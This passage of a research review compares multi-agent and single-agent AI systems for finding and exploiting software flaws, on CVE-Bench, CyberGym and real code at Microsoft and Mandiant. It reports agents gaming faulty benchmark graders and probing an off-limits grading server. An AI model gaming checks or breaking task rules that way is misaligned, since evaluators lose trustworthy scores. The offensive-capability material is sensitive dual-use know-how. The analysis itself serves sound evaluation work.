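In one run, though, the supervisor slowed the team down. The SQL specialist was attacking a billing system and had used sqlmap to confirm that one of the inputs was vulnerable. The supervisor then told it to write an attack by hand, without sqlmap. Its 12 attempts all failed. When the supervisor asked it to keep going, it returned to sqlmap and extracted the whole database, and the generalist delivered the secret table to the grader. A lone agent that kept using sqlmap would have finished sooner.

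When T-Agent had the description, database access fell to 30 percent of its successes. The researchers do not explain why. One plausible reason is that a description points the supervisor to the kind of flaw the program has, whereas a supervisor without one tends to choose the specialist that succeeds most often.

### What the attempts cost and how they failed

An attempt by T-Agent cost about $1.70 in model fees, with or without the description. AutoGPT cost $0.80 without it and $1.00 with it, while Cy-Agent cost $0.60 without it and $0.70 with it. T-Agent cost more because its agents read about 627,000 tokens per zero-day task, compared with 142,000 for Cy-Agent.

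Five zero-day attempts on all 40 tasks would cost about $340 with T-Agent, the team, and $160 with AutoGPT, a single generalist agent. Each succeeded on four flaws, so the cost per flaw would be $85 for T-Agent and $40 for AutoGPT. AutoGPT averaged about an hour per zero-day task, compared with 19 minutes for T-Agent. When given a description of the flaw, AutoGPT needed less than five minutes.

Zhu and colleagues list five common reasons for failure but do not count how often each occurred:

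- The agents did not explore enough of the possible attacks.
- They misused their tools, sqlmap in particular.
- They misunderstood the task. Cy-Agent, for instance, scanned every port of the target although the instructions named the right one.
- They spent rounds studying the grading server, which the rules put off limits.
- They could not reason their way through complex flaws, especially without a description.

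HPTSA had also explored too little, and it never found some of the vulnerable addresses. Using a supervisor with a fixed set of specialists did not solve that problem on CVE-Bench either.

### Two checks that agents could fool

In July 2025, Zhu, Jin and colleagues published a checklist for tests of AI agents in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, using CVE-Bench as a worked example. At least three of them had also built CVE-Bench, so they were partly auditing their own work. They found two faulty checks in CVE-Bench.

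One grading flaw concerned time-based SQL injection, in which an attacker makes the database pause and infers its contents from how long it takes to respond. The grader searched the database's log for the pause command. But a command can appear in the log as part of a query without running, so an agent could pass by sending the command somewhere it would not run. The auditors report that this inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points. Programs such as sqlmap routinely send pause commands, so a team that relied on such a program was especially likely to benefit.

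The other faulty check was meant to test whether an agent could make the web application contact the forbidden address. But the agent could also contact the address directly over the test network, and the grader counted that as a success too. The builders became suspicious when agents running on GPT-4o kept passing a task that should have required them to set up a malicious website. Blocking direct access lowered scores by up to 10 points.

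These numbers are hard to reconcile with the number of tasks the repairs affect. *CVE-Bench v2.0* says that the change to the SQL check affects nine of the 40 tasks and the change to the forbidden address affects three. Regrading those tasks could lower a score on the full set by at most 22.5 and 7.5 points, not 32.5 and 10. Chance differences between runs may explain some of the excess, or the percentages may refer to a smaller set of tasks.

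Subtracting 32.5 points from the published scores wouldn't correct them either, because none of them was that high. Fan and colleagues estimate that the best one-day score with five attempts was about 57.5 percent under the faulty SQL check and 12.5 percent under the repaired one. The 12.5 percent figure matches the original paper, so the published results may already have been free of this error. The audit shows that agents could fool the graders, but it doesn't establish how much of the 2025 scores came from doing so.

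Version 2.0 requires an agent to extract specific data from the database, and it accepts requests to the forbidden address only from the web application. It also fixes smaller faults, including two tasks that counted a failed login as a success and a payroll program that let agents open the administrator's page without logging in. Three tasks used the same version of an AI program called LoLLMs, so the builders altered them to stop agents from solving all three at once. The benchmark also now generates new secrets so that future models cannot learn them from the public code.

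These repairs cast the most doubt on AutoGPT's score. The chart by Zhu and colleagues shows four kinds of successful attack: database access, denial of service, administrator login and requests to the forbidden address. AutoGPT never succeeded at database access, so its successes must be among the other three, and version 2.0 repaired checks for two of those. AutoGPT was also instructed to continue until the grader registered a success. Nobody has reported how many of its successes were genuine.

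### The same team with newer models

Fan and colleagues ran T-Agent and Cy-Agent again in 2026 on version 2.1, which also replaced file uploads with remote code execution as one of the goals. They found another fault, in the WordPress tasks. The grader could record the database's starting state before WordPress had finished setting up, then count WordPress's own changes as a successful attack. They corrected this before running their tests. Scores from version 2.1 without the correction may be too high.

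They used four models with openly accessible weights or interfaces, all released between July 2025 and February 2026. They also tested a minimal agent that issues one shell command at a time, with no planner or specialists, and their own system, CyberEvolver, which revises its scaffold after failed attempts. The table gives the percentage of the 40 flaws that each exploited, first without a description of the flaw and then with one.

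| Agent and attempts | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Kimi-K2.5 | MiniMax-M2.5 | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal agent, 1 | 13.0 / 16.9 | 18.3 / 26.1 | 13.4 / 15.8 | 14.7 / 16.8 |
| Minimal agent, 4 | 14.7 / 24.8 | 19.8 / 34.5 | 16.9 / 24.6 | 15.0 / 24.2 |
| Minimal agent, 16 | 15.0 / 27.5 | 20.0 / 37.5 | 17.5 / 30.0 | 15.0 / 27.5 |
| Cy-Agent, 4 | 15.0 / 12.5 | 22.5 / 30.0 | 17.5 / 25.0 | 17.5 / 20.0 |
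| T-Agent, 4 | 17.5 / 20.0 | 35.0 / 37.5 | 20.0 / 32.5 | 22.5 / 22.5 |
| CyberEvolver, up to 16 | 25.0 / 32.5 | 37.5 / 45.0 | 27.5 / 40.0 | 32.5 / 32.5 |

Without the description, repeated attempts barely helped the minimal agent. The share of flaws it exploited, averaged across the four models, rose from 15 percent with one attempt to 17 percent with 16. With Qwen, it exploited the same six flaws in nearly every run, for an average of about 5.9, and none of the other 34 in any of the 16 runs.

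With the description, the minimal agent averaged 19 percent with one attempt and 31 percent with 16. An agent that knows what to attack probably fails differently each time, for instance through a malformed command, so another attempt has a real chance of succeeding. Without that knowledge, an agent seems to start every attempt with the same few ideas and miss the same flaws.

In the zero-day setting, T-Agent exploited more flaws in four attempts than the minimal agent did in 16, with every model, so its advantage does not come only from having more attempts. It also beat Cy-Agent in all eight comparisons. Here the SQL tool cannot be the whole reason, because sqlmap was available in the sandbox all the agents used.

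But the margins are mostly small. T-Agent's zero-day lead over Cy-Agent was five flaws with Kimi, two with Qwen and one with each of the other models. Even with Kimi, the 95 percent confidence intervals for T-Agent's 14 flaws out of 40 and Cy-Agent's nine overlap widely, at about 22 to 50 percent and 12 to 38 percent. The team also did more work per attempt. Fan and colleagues limited the single agents to 30 steps but ran the teams with their default settings, and did not match the agents' costs, so a single agent with a longer run might have caught up.

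In the one-day test, with the description and four attempts, T-Agent beat the minimal agent when using Kimi and MiniMax but lost to it when using DeepSeek and Qwen. The team therefore has no consistent advantage over a very simple agent when the description already identifies where to look. This would be expected if the team helps mainly by trying different kinds of attack.

With four attempts, the minimal agent averaged 17 percent without the description and 27 percent with it. T-Agent averaged 24 percent without the description, so the team closed about two thirds of the gap that this kind of design was meant to close, compared with a little over a third in the first test of HPTSA. Without Kimi, the share falls to about half.

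All four models were released more than a year after the flaws became public, so the flaws may have appeared in their training data. This affects every row of the table, so it is a bigger problem for the absolute scores than for the comparison between agents. Fan and colleagues ran each rival system in "the closest available configuration" to the original, so their T-Agent may differ somewhat from the 2025 version.

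The rerun makes one common summary of the benchmark outdated. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing*, published in July 2026, still concludes from the original results that current agents exploit fewer than 15 percent of real flaws, even when given a description of the flaw. In the rerun, only Cy-Agent with DeepSeek scored that low in the one-day setting.

### An agent that changes its own scaffold

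CyberEvolver had the highest score with every model in both settings. Without the description, it exploited between 25 and 37.5 percent of the flaws. It starts as the minimal agent, not a team of specialists, and uses the record of each failure to produce altered versions of itself for the same target, with up to 16 attempts in total.

With CyberEvolver's revisions, each model exploited four to seven more flaws in the zero-day setting than the minimal agent did in 16 unchanged attempts, and two to four more in the one-day setting. Like T-Agent, CyberEvolver helped most when the agent had to find the flaw itself. Both systems give the agent something different to do after a failure, rather than having it repeat the same attempt.

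The revisions had to fit the target. Fan and colleagues also tested ACE, which builds a shared set of written lessons from many tasks. In the zero-day setting, ACE did no better than 16 attempts by the unchanged agent, and with MiniMax it did worse. When they kept separate lessons for each target, ACE's score with Kimi rose from 20 to 27.5 percent, still below CyberEvolver's 37.5 percent.

CyberEvolver's lead over T-Agent is less certain than its lead over the minimal agent. With Kimi, it led T-Agent by a single flaw. CyberEvolver also had up to 16 attempts, while T-Agent had four. Fan and colleagues argue that more attempts would hardly have helped T-Agent, because fixed scaffolds stop improving after about four. But they showed this with the minimal agent, and T-Agent's supervisors might vary their approach more between attempts.

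*PenForge* reports similar gains from fitting the agents to the target. It creates a specialist for each kind of attack as needed, whereas T-Agent has a fixed list of specialists. It exploited 12 of the 40 flaws (30 percent) in the zero-day setting, but this does not show which design is better because the model and test conditions were different.

### OpenAI's 90 percent

The highest zero-day score among the published results Fan and colleagues compiled is 90 percent, OpenAI's February 2026 figure for its own model, GPT-5.3-Codex. That is more than twice what any agent achieved in the rerun. OpenAI's figure is for single attempts, whereas T-Agent's best result, 35 percent, took four attempts.

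Besides testing a different model, OpenAI used version 1.0 of the benchmark and only 34 of its 40 tasks. Fan and colleagues therefore decline to compare OpenAI's score directly with results on version 2.1.

Leaving out six tasks cannot explain the difference. Ninety percent of 34 is about 31, so even if the model had failed all six omitted tasks, it would have exploited more than three quarters of the full set. The graders are a more serious concern, because the two faulty checks that the auditors described affect 12 tasks. If all 12 were in OpenAI's selection and every success on them was false, about 19 genuine successes would remain, just under half of the 40 tasks. That would still be more than any system in the rerun managed without the description. The true number could be lower, though, because version 1.0 had other faults and a stronger model may be better at finding shortcuts that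 its testers overlooked.

The list contains no result for T-Agent running on GPT-5.3-Codex, so it doesn't show whether a planner and specialists would help a model that already does this well.

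## A controlled comparison of five ways to organise the agents

The tests of HPTSA and T-Agent could not separate the effect of dividing the work from that of different prompts, tools or numbers of steps. David and Gervais (2026) tried to isolate the effect of dividing the work in *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks* by running five ways of organising the agents on the same 20 targets, with the same prompts, tools and budget limits.

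Ten of the targets are web services written in Python. The other ten, which the researchers call binary targets, are C programs that accept commands over a network. Each target has one deliberate flaw, and no two flaws belong to the same class. The researchers ran each structure against every target with each of three models from 2025 (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4 and Kimi K2), once with the source code and once without it. The 600 runs (5 × 3 × 20 × 2) cost $40.88 in model fees. The agents never got a description of the flaw. A run counted as a validated detection if the agent named the right class of flaw and showed, through a working exploit or a similar effect, that the flaw was real.

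### How the five structures work

The structures differ mainly in who draws up the list of suspected flaws and how many of the suspicions they go on to test.

- One agent ranks the flaws it suspects and works down the list until an exploit succeeds or the list runs out.
- Three independent agents each do the lone agent's whole job without communicating. The system keeps the best result, and a confirmed exploit beats an unconfirmed claim.
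- In the voting team, three agents examine the target separately and each votes for its leading suspicion. The team tests the winner and, if that fails, the runner-up.
- In the planner-led team, a planner ranks the suspicions but passes on only the first. An exploit specialist tests it, and a validator checks any success again.
- The two-branch hybrid tests the planner's first suspicion in one branch and a single alternative in the other, then keeps the stronger result.

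The table shows how often each structure succeeded. David and Gervais calculated the 95 percent intervals by resampling the 20 targets 10,000 times, so the intervals show how much a score depends on which targets are in the set.

| Structure | Validated, all runs | Cost per validated finding | Validated with source code | Validated without source code (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 50.8% | $0.058 | 68.3% | 33.3% (16.7–51.7) |
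| Three independent agents | 64.2% | $0.143 | 75.0% | 53.3% (33.3–73.3) |
| Voting team | 45.8% | $0.212 | 66.7% | 25.0% (10.0–41.7) |
| Planner-led team | 36.7% | $0.115 | 53.3% | 20.0% (8.3–35.0) |
| Two-branch hybrid | 51.7% | $0.155 | 71.7% | 31.7% (15.0–48.3) |

The intervals are wide because there are only 20 targets. But all five structures were tested on the same ones, so David and Gervais could also compare them target by target. Without the source code, the independent agents beat the lone agent by 20 points, with an interval of 8.3 to 33.3. With the source code, the lead was 6.7 points, with an interval of 0 to 15, so the advantage in that case may be very small.

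Spending differed even though the budget limits were equal. Multiplying the cost per finding by the success rate gives about 3 cents per run for the lone agent and 9 cents for the three independent agents. In 120 runs, the independent agents validated 77 flaws, compared with 61 for the lone agent. The 16 extra findings cost about $7.50, or 47 cents each, which is eight times the lone agent's average. On programs this small, anyone who badly wanted to find the flaw would still pay that. At several dollars per attempt, as with HPTSA, the choice between one agent and three would be harder.

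### Why the planner-led team came last

The planner-led team acted only on its first guess. If the planner suspected SQL injection and the flaw was something else, the specialist tested for SQL injection, failed, and the run ended. The validator could not help because it only rechecked the planner's suspicion. The lone agent would have moved on to the next item on its list.

Scores roughly rose with the number of guesses each structure could test. The planner-led team could test one guess and scored 36.7 percent. The voting team and the hybrid could test two, and scored 45.8 and 51.7 percent. The lone agent, which could test its whole list, scored 50.8 percent, and the team of three agents, each with its own list, scored 64.2 percent. If the planner's first guess was about as good as the lone agent's, then roughly 17 of the lone agent's 61 successes came from a later guess. The planner-led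 team also cost about 40 percent more per run than the lone agent, so there was no reason to use it on these targets.

This is a poor result for a planner that can choose only once, but HPTSA's manager could try another specialist after a failure. That difference may explain why a hierarchy came last here even though HPTSA did much worse when Zhu and colleagues removed its hierarchy. Neither experiment compared a planner that can revise its choice with a single agent that has the same budget and works through its own list.

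### Three tries at the same target

The winning team's three agents have the same prompt, never exchange information and do not specialise. In effect, the system runs a lone agent three times and keeps the attempt that worked, so its score is close to the lone agent's pass@3.

If each of three attempts had a 50.8 percent chance of success and the attempts were unrelated, the chance of at least one success would be

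1 − (1 − 0.508)^3 ≈ 0.88

or 88 percent. The three agents managed 64.2 percent, so they tended to fail on the same targets.

Most of this shortfall comes from targets that were either very easy or out of reach. There were 40 combinations of a target with or without its source code, and each had 15 runs. Every run succeeded in 11 of the combinations and every run failed in another 11, so a further attempt made no difference there. In the other 18, the lone agent succeeded in 28 of 54 runs and the three independent agents in 44. Three unrelated attempts at the lone agent's rate would have succeeded in about 48, so on these targets the three agents did almost as well as unrelated attempts would have.

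No structure validated the flaws in four of the C programs, even with the source code. Two of the four had memory errors (a buffer overflow and a use of memory that the program had already released), which the agents named correctly in all 15 runs when they had the code. They also often named the other two flaws, a race condition and a predictable security token. So either the agents could not build working exploits or the validation step could not recognise them, and more agents of the same kind would not have solved either problem.

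Three other C programs are better examples of a blind spot. They contained a password written into the code, a file path that an outsider could control and an unchecked memory read. Agents validated these flaws in 67 to 100 percent of runs when they had the source code, but found none of them in 45 runs without it.

Keeping the best of several results also requires a reliable way to tell which one is best. An exploit is unusually easy to check, because it either has the intended effect or does not. Checking is harder when a tool reports every flaw it suspects. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) ran systems for penetration testing three times on each target. Repetition substantially increased the share of known flaws that one system found, but some set-ups accumulated so many false positives that repeated testing might be impractical.

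How much repeated attempts help also depends on the target. They barely helped the minimal agent in the zero-day rerun of CVE-Bench, where the targets are complete web applications and an agent can return to the same few pages on every attempt. David and Gervais used targets so small that a fresh attempt has a fair chance of reaching the right idea.

### Source code and type of program mattered more

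The five structures together validated 67.0 percent of the flaws with the source code and 32.7 percent without it. The gap between target types was larger, with 74.3 percent validated for web targets and 25.3 percent for binary targets. Changing from one agent to the best team added only 13 percentage points. The choice of model made the least difference, with the three models scoring between 47.5 and 52.0 percent.

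The two larger effects also compound. Agents validated 88 percent of the web flaws with the source code and 61 percent without it. On the binary targets, losing the source code cut their score from 46 percent to about 5 percent, or seven successes in 150 runs. A web service usually replies in readable text that an agent can use, whereas a C program that expects commands in its own format may reveal very little to an agent that cannot read the code.

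David and Gervais conclude that the main difficulty with binary targets is often exploiting the flaw rather than naming it. They base this on 49 runs in which the agents named the right class of flaw but could not validate it. All 49 runs were on the four C programs that no structure ever solved, and the agents had the source code each time. Without the source code, they usually failed to name the flaw. The conclusion therefore applies to these four programs when the agents can read the source, and the runs provide little evidence about binary targets in general.

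### What programs of 44 lines leave out

The 20 targets range from 15 to 44 lines of code. Two of the main arguments for a team of agents hardly apply to programs this small. A lone agent will not fill its context window with 44 lines, and the programs have few pages or commands for a planner to overlook, as HPTSA's planner did.

David and Gervais also built two longer targets, of about 10,000 and 13,000 lines, most of which are distractions. They ran these separately and say two targets are too few to change their main conclusions.

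Having exactly one flaw per program simplifies the job further. A real application may have several flaws, or none that matter, and a tester has to decide when to stop looking. With only one flaw to find, the comparison also cannot show one possible advantage of a team, that different agents might find different flaws in the same program.

The agents' roles also differ little, since several of their titles mark only a place in the sequence of work and come with no separate instructions. The 600 runs therefore compare ways of passing work between similar agents, and they do not show what specialists equipped like HPTSA's would add. Each combination of structure, model, target and access had only one run, so the results for single targets are less certain than the averages.

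*Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 open-source systems for penetration testing on somewhat larger targets. Each system used the same model and had two attempts at each of 22 web challenges. More elaborate systems took the top two places, with 88 and 83 points out of a possible 130, but three systems that worked as single agents also finished in the top six, with 77, 68 and 55 points. Two of these three had helper agents available but never called them.

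The system that scored 83 points has a planner that revises its plan during the attack, which the planner-led team in the 600 runs could not do. But another system with such a planner scored only 32, so that ability is not enough to make a good team. Peng and colleagues found that a single agent can compete with most teams. But they did not equalise the number of tokens, and the 13 systems differ in memory, tools and documents as well as structure, so their results cannot show what dividing the work contributes.

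### Equal budgets outside security

Researchers in other fields have controlled token use more strictly. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared one agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, including web research, software repair and financial analysis. It used nine models and gave the single agent and the teams the same token budget for reasoning, an average of 4,800 tokens per trial. On average, the teams did 0.3 percent worse than the single agent, effectively no difference.

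That average combines large gains on some tasks with large losses on others. In financial analysis, a planner-led team raised the success rate from 34.9 to 63.1 percent, because its agents could study company filings, news and operations in parallel. In a crafting game where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did worse than one agent. Independent agents did worst, with a success rate of 17.0 percent, compared with 56.8 percent for the lone agent.

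Attacking a program involves both kinds of work. Several agents can look for flaws in different places at once, but most exploits require steps in a fixed order. This suggests that a team should help more with finding a flaw than with exploiting it. T-Agent's results on CVE-Bench fit this prediction, since it consistently beat a minimal agent only when the agents were not given the description of the flaw.

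Independent agents came last in this study but first in the 600 runs, probably because the systems combined their work differently. Kim and colleagues joined the agents' answers without comparing them, so errors went straight into the final answer, whereas David and Gervais kept an answer that had passed a test. Independent attempts are valuable when answers can be checked easily and reliably, which is possible more often in security than in financial analysis.

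Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a lone agent succeeds on more than about 45 percent of tasks. The 600 runs seem to fit this rule, because the independent agents gained much more where the lone agent scored 33 percent than where it scored 68 percent. But a high score leaves less room for improvement however the agents are organised. The statistical evidence is also weaker than the precise threshold suggests, because the effect falls short of conventional significance once the researchers correct for the number of effects they tested.

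The budgets in that study may not have been fully equal either. The planner-led teams succeeded about as often as the lone agent overall, but the paper reports less than a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens for them. That implies they used about three times as many tokens in total. If so, the comparison makes the teams look better than they would on an equal budget.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, offer a theoretical reason to expect one agent to do at least as well. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in the lone agent's context, and M the messages that the members of a team pass to one another. The team writes M using only what is in C, so a theorem called the data processing inequality gives

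I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. An agent that sees only the messages cannot know more about the answer than one that sees the full context, and a summary may leave out something important.

The experiments compared a single agent with five kinds of team on questions that require several facts, giving each the same limit on reasoning tokens. At 1,000 tokens, the single agent answered 41.8 percent correctly on average and the best kind of team 38.8 percent. At 10,000 tokens, the two were almost level. Teams had a clear lead only at 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning.

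The theorem describes what an ideal agent could do, but real models use long contexts imperfectly. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70 percent of the context with random words, a team that worked through the question in stages overtook the lone agent. Adding irrelevant sentences did not have this effect. A team may therefore help when an agent's context is badly corrupted.

The argument also assumes that the lone agent and the team start from the same information. In these experiments they did, because the agents had no tools and could not look anything up. But an agent attacking a website gets new information with every request it sends. Three agents that explore different pages can together learn more about the site than one agent that keeps returning to the login form, and the theorem does not rule this out. The argument is a good reason not to split up reasoning about evidence that one agent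 can already see, but a much weaker reason not to split up the search for new evidence.

### Planners that hand the work to ordinary software

A planner also needs something that can carry out its instructions. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this matters in attacks on simulated company networks of 22 to 50 machines. In the system, also called Incalmo, a language model plans the attack as a series of broad tasks, such as scanning a network, moving to another machine or copying data out. Conventional programs carry out the tasks, and a database stores the information the system has gathered.

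With Claude Sonnet 4 as the planner, Incalmo reached at least one important machine or file in 37 of 40 networks. The same model working directly through a command line did so in only three. When the researchers replaced the broad tasks with 19 smaller actions for the planner to choose from, all ten models failed in all ten networks tested.

They then replaced the conventional programs with language-model agents in three of the networks, using Claude Sonnet 3.5 for both the planner and its helpers. The system failed in every network when agents replaced all five programs, but it could often still succeed when an agent replaced only one. For example, it succeeded in all three networks when a language-model agent handled only the moves between machines.

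One explanation is that a chain of tasks fails if any one of them fails. An agent that completed each of five tasks 70 percent of the time would complete all five only 17 percent of the time. Using a conventional program that nearly always works for one of the tasks removes most of the risk of failure there. T-Agent benefited from sqlmap in a similar way.

The replacement experiment is small, and each language-model helper had at most ten interactions per task, which may have been too few. Singer and colleagues saw similar results with Sonnet 4, but newer models may make better helpers. The networks also had no defenders. The attacks relied on known vulnerabilities, so Incalmo's conventional programs could look up a ready-made exploit in a library, which is impossible for a flaw nobody has reported. The researchers suggest adding language-model agents for such flaws, but the planner would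 then lack the reliable helpers that made Incalmo work.

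## Multi-agent systems that found new flaws in real source code

Incalmo could look up ready-made exploits because its targets had known flaws. In 2026, several companies reported that teams of agents had found previously unreported flaws in software that people use. The agents could read the source code, so they did not have HPTSA's problem with addresses that no link leads to. In several projects, people checked the flaws before counting them.

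If a program's maker confirms and patches a newly found flaw, the flaw was almost certainly real, and no model can have memorised its catalogue entry beforehand. In both respects, such a finding is better evidence than a benchmark score. But nobody knows how many flaws Windows contains, so Microsoft can count the flaws it found but not the ones it missed. The count also doesn't show whether one agent with the same model and budget would have found as many. Testing that requires running a single agent on the same code, and the companies rarely published such a run.

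### MDASH and 16 flaws in Windows

Microsoft announced MDASH, short for "multi-model agentic scanning harness", in May 2026. According to Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026), it has more than 100 specialised agents and works in five stages:

- In preparation, the system indexes the source code, studies past changes to it and maps the places where an attacker could reach the program.
- In scanning, auditor agents read the code along those routes and write up suspected flaws with their evidence.
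- In validation, agents called debaters argue for and against each suspicion, in particular whether an attacker could reach the code and exploit it.
- In deduplication, the system merges reports of the same flaw.
- In the proof stage, agents build an input that should trigger the flaw and run it, if the type of flaw allows this.

The agents run on several models: a strong one for the hardest reasoning, cheaper ones for the many rounds of debate, and a second strong one for an independent opinion. The system gives a suspected flaw more weight if a debater cannot refute it. Microsoft's engineers designed the agents by studying past CVEs and their patches. Experts can also add plug-ins that supply knowledge the models lack, such as the rules of a private file format.

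MDASH's auditors work independently and the system merges their results, whereas HPTSA's manager chose the next specialist after each failure. MDASH is therefore more like the independent agents that came first in David and Gervais's 600 runs. Those agents also relied on a test to pick out the good results.

Microsoft credits its engineering teams, using MDASH, with 16 CVEs in Windows networking and authentication. Ten are in tcpip.sys, the driver that handles internet traffic. Microsoft rates four as critical, and each of these could let an attacker run code on someone else's machine. Six others allow only denial of service. Microsoft found, patched and rated the flaws itself, but it has little reason to patch flaws that do not exist. It is less clear how much the agents did alone, since Microsoft says in its announcement that MDASH "helped researchers find" the flaws. Microsoft also presents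 all 16 as part of May's monthly update, although it patched two of the critical ones in April.

Microsoft describes those two flaws in detail and explains "why single-model systems missed" them. In one, a function releases its reference to a piece of memory and then, after several checks and branches, uses the memory again. In the other, two parts of the program treat the same memory as their own, and both release it. Tracing that mistake requires reading six source files. In both cases, the code performs the same operation correctly elsewhere, and Microsoft designed the auditors to notice such contrasts.

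Microsoft's announcement reports no run in which a single-model system examined this code. Its explanation applies to a model that sees one function or one file at a time, but a single agent with file tools can open all six files and search for similar passages. Single agents have found unknown flaws in large programs. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) credits Claude Opus 4.6 with more than 500. Neither that record nor Microsoft's announcement shows whether a single agent would have found these two flaws.

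Microsoft also tested MDASH on code whose flaws the company already knew. StorageDrive, a sample driver for job interviews, contains 21 planted flaws and has never been public. MDASH found all 21 in one run with no false positives. On older versions of two Windows components, it rediscovered 96 percent of 28 confirmed flaws in clfs.sys, which manages log files, and all seven in tcpip.sys.

The StorageDrive result is the cleaner of the two because the engineers had designed the agents from past CVEs, and Microsoft does not say whether those included the 35 flaws in the other test. The engineers also wrote a plug-in for proving flaws in clfs.sys. Seven out of seven is compatible with a true rate as low as 65 percent, by Wilson's method. Microsoft warns that the results do not predict how many future flaws MDASH will find. It gives no single-agent score for either test.

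### What 88 percent on CyberGym measures

MDASH also scored 88.45 percent on the public benchmark CyberGym, or about 1,333 of its 1,507 tasks. This was the highest score on the leaderboard at the time, and the next highest was 83.1 percent.

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) builds its tasks from past flaws in 188 open-source projects. The flaws come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds programs large numbers of random inputs and reports the ones that cause crashes. Most are memory errors in C and C++ programs, and the median project has 387,491 lines of code. To pass, an agent must produce an input that crashes the unpatched program but not the patched version, so nobody has to judge the result by hand.

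CyberGym has four levels, and each gives the agent more than the last:

| Level | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| 0 | The source code before the patch |
| 1 | The same code and a description of the flaw |
| 2 | Also a record of where the program crashed |
| 3 | Also the patch and the patched source code |

Level 1 is the standard task. The description has a median length of 24 words and usually says what type of flaw it is, roughly where it is and what causes it. Fang and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same kind of help in their one-day test, though Wang and colleagues reserve the term "one-day" for level 3, where the agent also sees the patch. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) calls level 1 the most realistic of the four levels, because a developer often has a bug report and must work out how to trigger the bug. Level 1 therefore suits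 tests of how agents handle bug reports, but it does not test whether they can find a flaw on their own.

Microsoft ran level 1, so its 88.45 percent score measures how often MDASH reproduced a flaw that someone had already described. Only the 16 CVEs are evidence that MDASH found previously unknown flaws.

The description makes a large difference. When Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 in OpenHands, a general-purpose coding agent, it reproduced 3.5 percent of the flaws at level 0 and about 9.4 percent at level 1. The level 0 figure somewhat understates what the agent found, because a crash caused by a different flaw earns no credit. *Ulysses* (2026), which presents a scaffold for attacking web applications, reports a similar effect. Its agent exploited four of 25 applications on its own and ten when given the flaw's location.

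MDASH also depended on the descriptions. Microsoft examined the failures in which MDASH had searched the wrong part of the code, and 82 percent came from tasks with vague descriptions that named no function or file.

A model cannot attempt CyberGym without a scaffold, and its score depends on how many steps, attempts and tokens the scaffold allows. Wang and colleagues raised GPT-5's score from 7.7 to 22.0 percent on a subset of 300 tasks by letting it reason for longer. That gain is more than twice MDASH's lead over the next entry on the leaderboard. Some press coverage, such as Neowin's *Microsoft unveils MDASH, a multi-model agentic AI system that beats Anthropic's Mythos*, is therefore misleading in treating the leaderboard as a contest between MDASH and a single model.

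Microsoft concludes that the system around the models contributed substantially, because MDASH used generally available models. This argument would be strong if the same models had scored much lower in a simple scaffold with the same budget, but Microsoft reports neither that comparison nor the cost of the run.

CyberGym provides some evidence for combining different agents. Wang and colleagues ran four single-agent scaffolds on GPT-4.1, each at an average cost of about $2 per task. The scaffolds had similar scores but solved different tasks, and together they solved 18.4 percent, nearly double the best individual score. Part of that gain must come from having four attempts. The agents never communicated, so the result supports using varied agents and repeated attempts, but it doesn't show whether adding a planner helps.

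The same researchers also had OpenHands search the current versions of 431 projects for new flaws, without giving it any description of them. It found seven with GPT-4.1 and 22 with GPT-5, including four found with both, for a total of 25. OpenHands, a single agent running on 2025 models, therefore found more new flaws than the 16 found by Microsoft's system. This doesn't show which system is better, because they searched different code and different numbers of projects, but it does show that a single agent can find unknown flaws in real code.

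### Mandiant puts people at both ends

Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, uses a chain of agents called the Agentic Vulnerability Discovery Harness (AVDH). According to Google Cloud's *Staying Ahead of Adversarial AI Through Agentic Source Code Review* (2026), Mandiant uses AVDH in code reviews, penetration tests and responses to real attacks.

Help Net Security's *Google’s AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* describes the steps the agents follow. The first agent identifies the kind of software and which parts to skip, and a person reviews its findings before the other agents start. Other agents then search every file in scope for places where user input enters the program. For each place, they gather the relevant code, such as permission checks, which may be spread across many files. Two kinds of specialist agent then propose flaws. One looks for faulty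 access control, and the other looks for dangerous data flows, such as those that lead to SQL injection.

Several agents, run at a setting that makes their reasoning more varied, assess each suspected flaw, and another agent combines their views into a verdict. Because AVDH assesses each suspected flaw separately, a correct one does not need more votes than the others, as it did in David and Gervais's voting team. Finally, a consultant tries to reproduce each confirmed flaw by running an exploit, and discards the flaw if the exploit fails.

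Going through every file in a fixed order also avoids a weakness of HPTSA, whose planner could miss part of the target. The human review at the start matters too, because no later agent would examine a file that was skipped by mistake.

During an investigation into stolen company source code, AVDH found more than 100 verified, serious flaws in two days. Over ten months, it scanned tens of millions of lines of code and produced tens of thousands of findings. In widely used web extensions and open-source projects, it has found dozens of flaws that qualify for a CVE number. Twelve have received one, and about another dozen are going through disclosure. Flaws in a client's private code do not normally enter the public catalogue, so the ratio of CVE numbers to findings does not measure AVDH's accuracy. The published figures do not include the share of findings that survived the final check.

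Mandiant graded AVDH on synthetic programs with deliberate flaws because models may have seen the public collections during training. Testers also know which flaws the synthetic code contains, so they can count misses as well as successes. But planted flaws may be tidier than the ones programmers make by accident. Help Net Security's account doesn't include scores from these tests or a result for an agent working alone.

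### Twenty dollars to find a flaw, and more to check it

Researchers from the security companies TrendAI and CHT Security built a similar system in three days and used it to scan WordPress plug-ins. Help Net Security's *$20 per zero-day is already the WordPress plugin reality* reports that the system found more than 300 critical flaws in 72 hours. It analyses a plug-in's code, sets up a working copy of the site and tests the suspected flaw in a real browser. A program called AgentForge coordinated 95 such tasks, which used about 222 million tokens.

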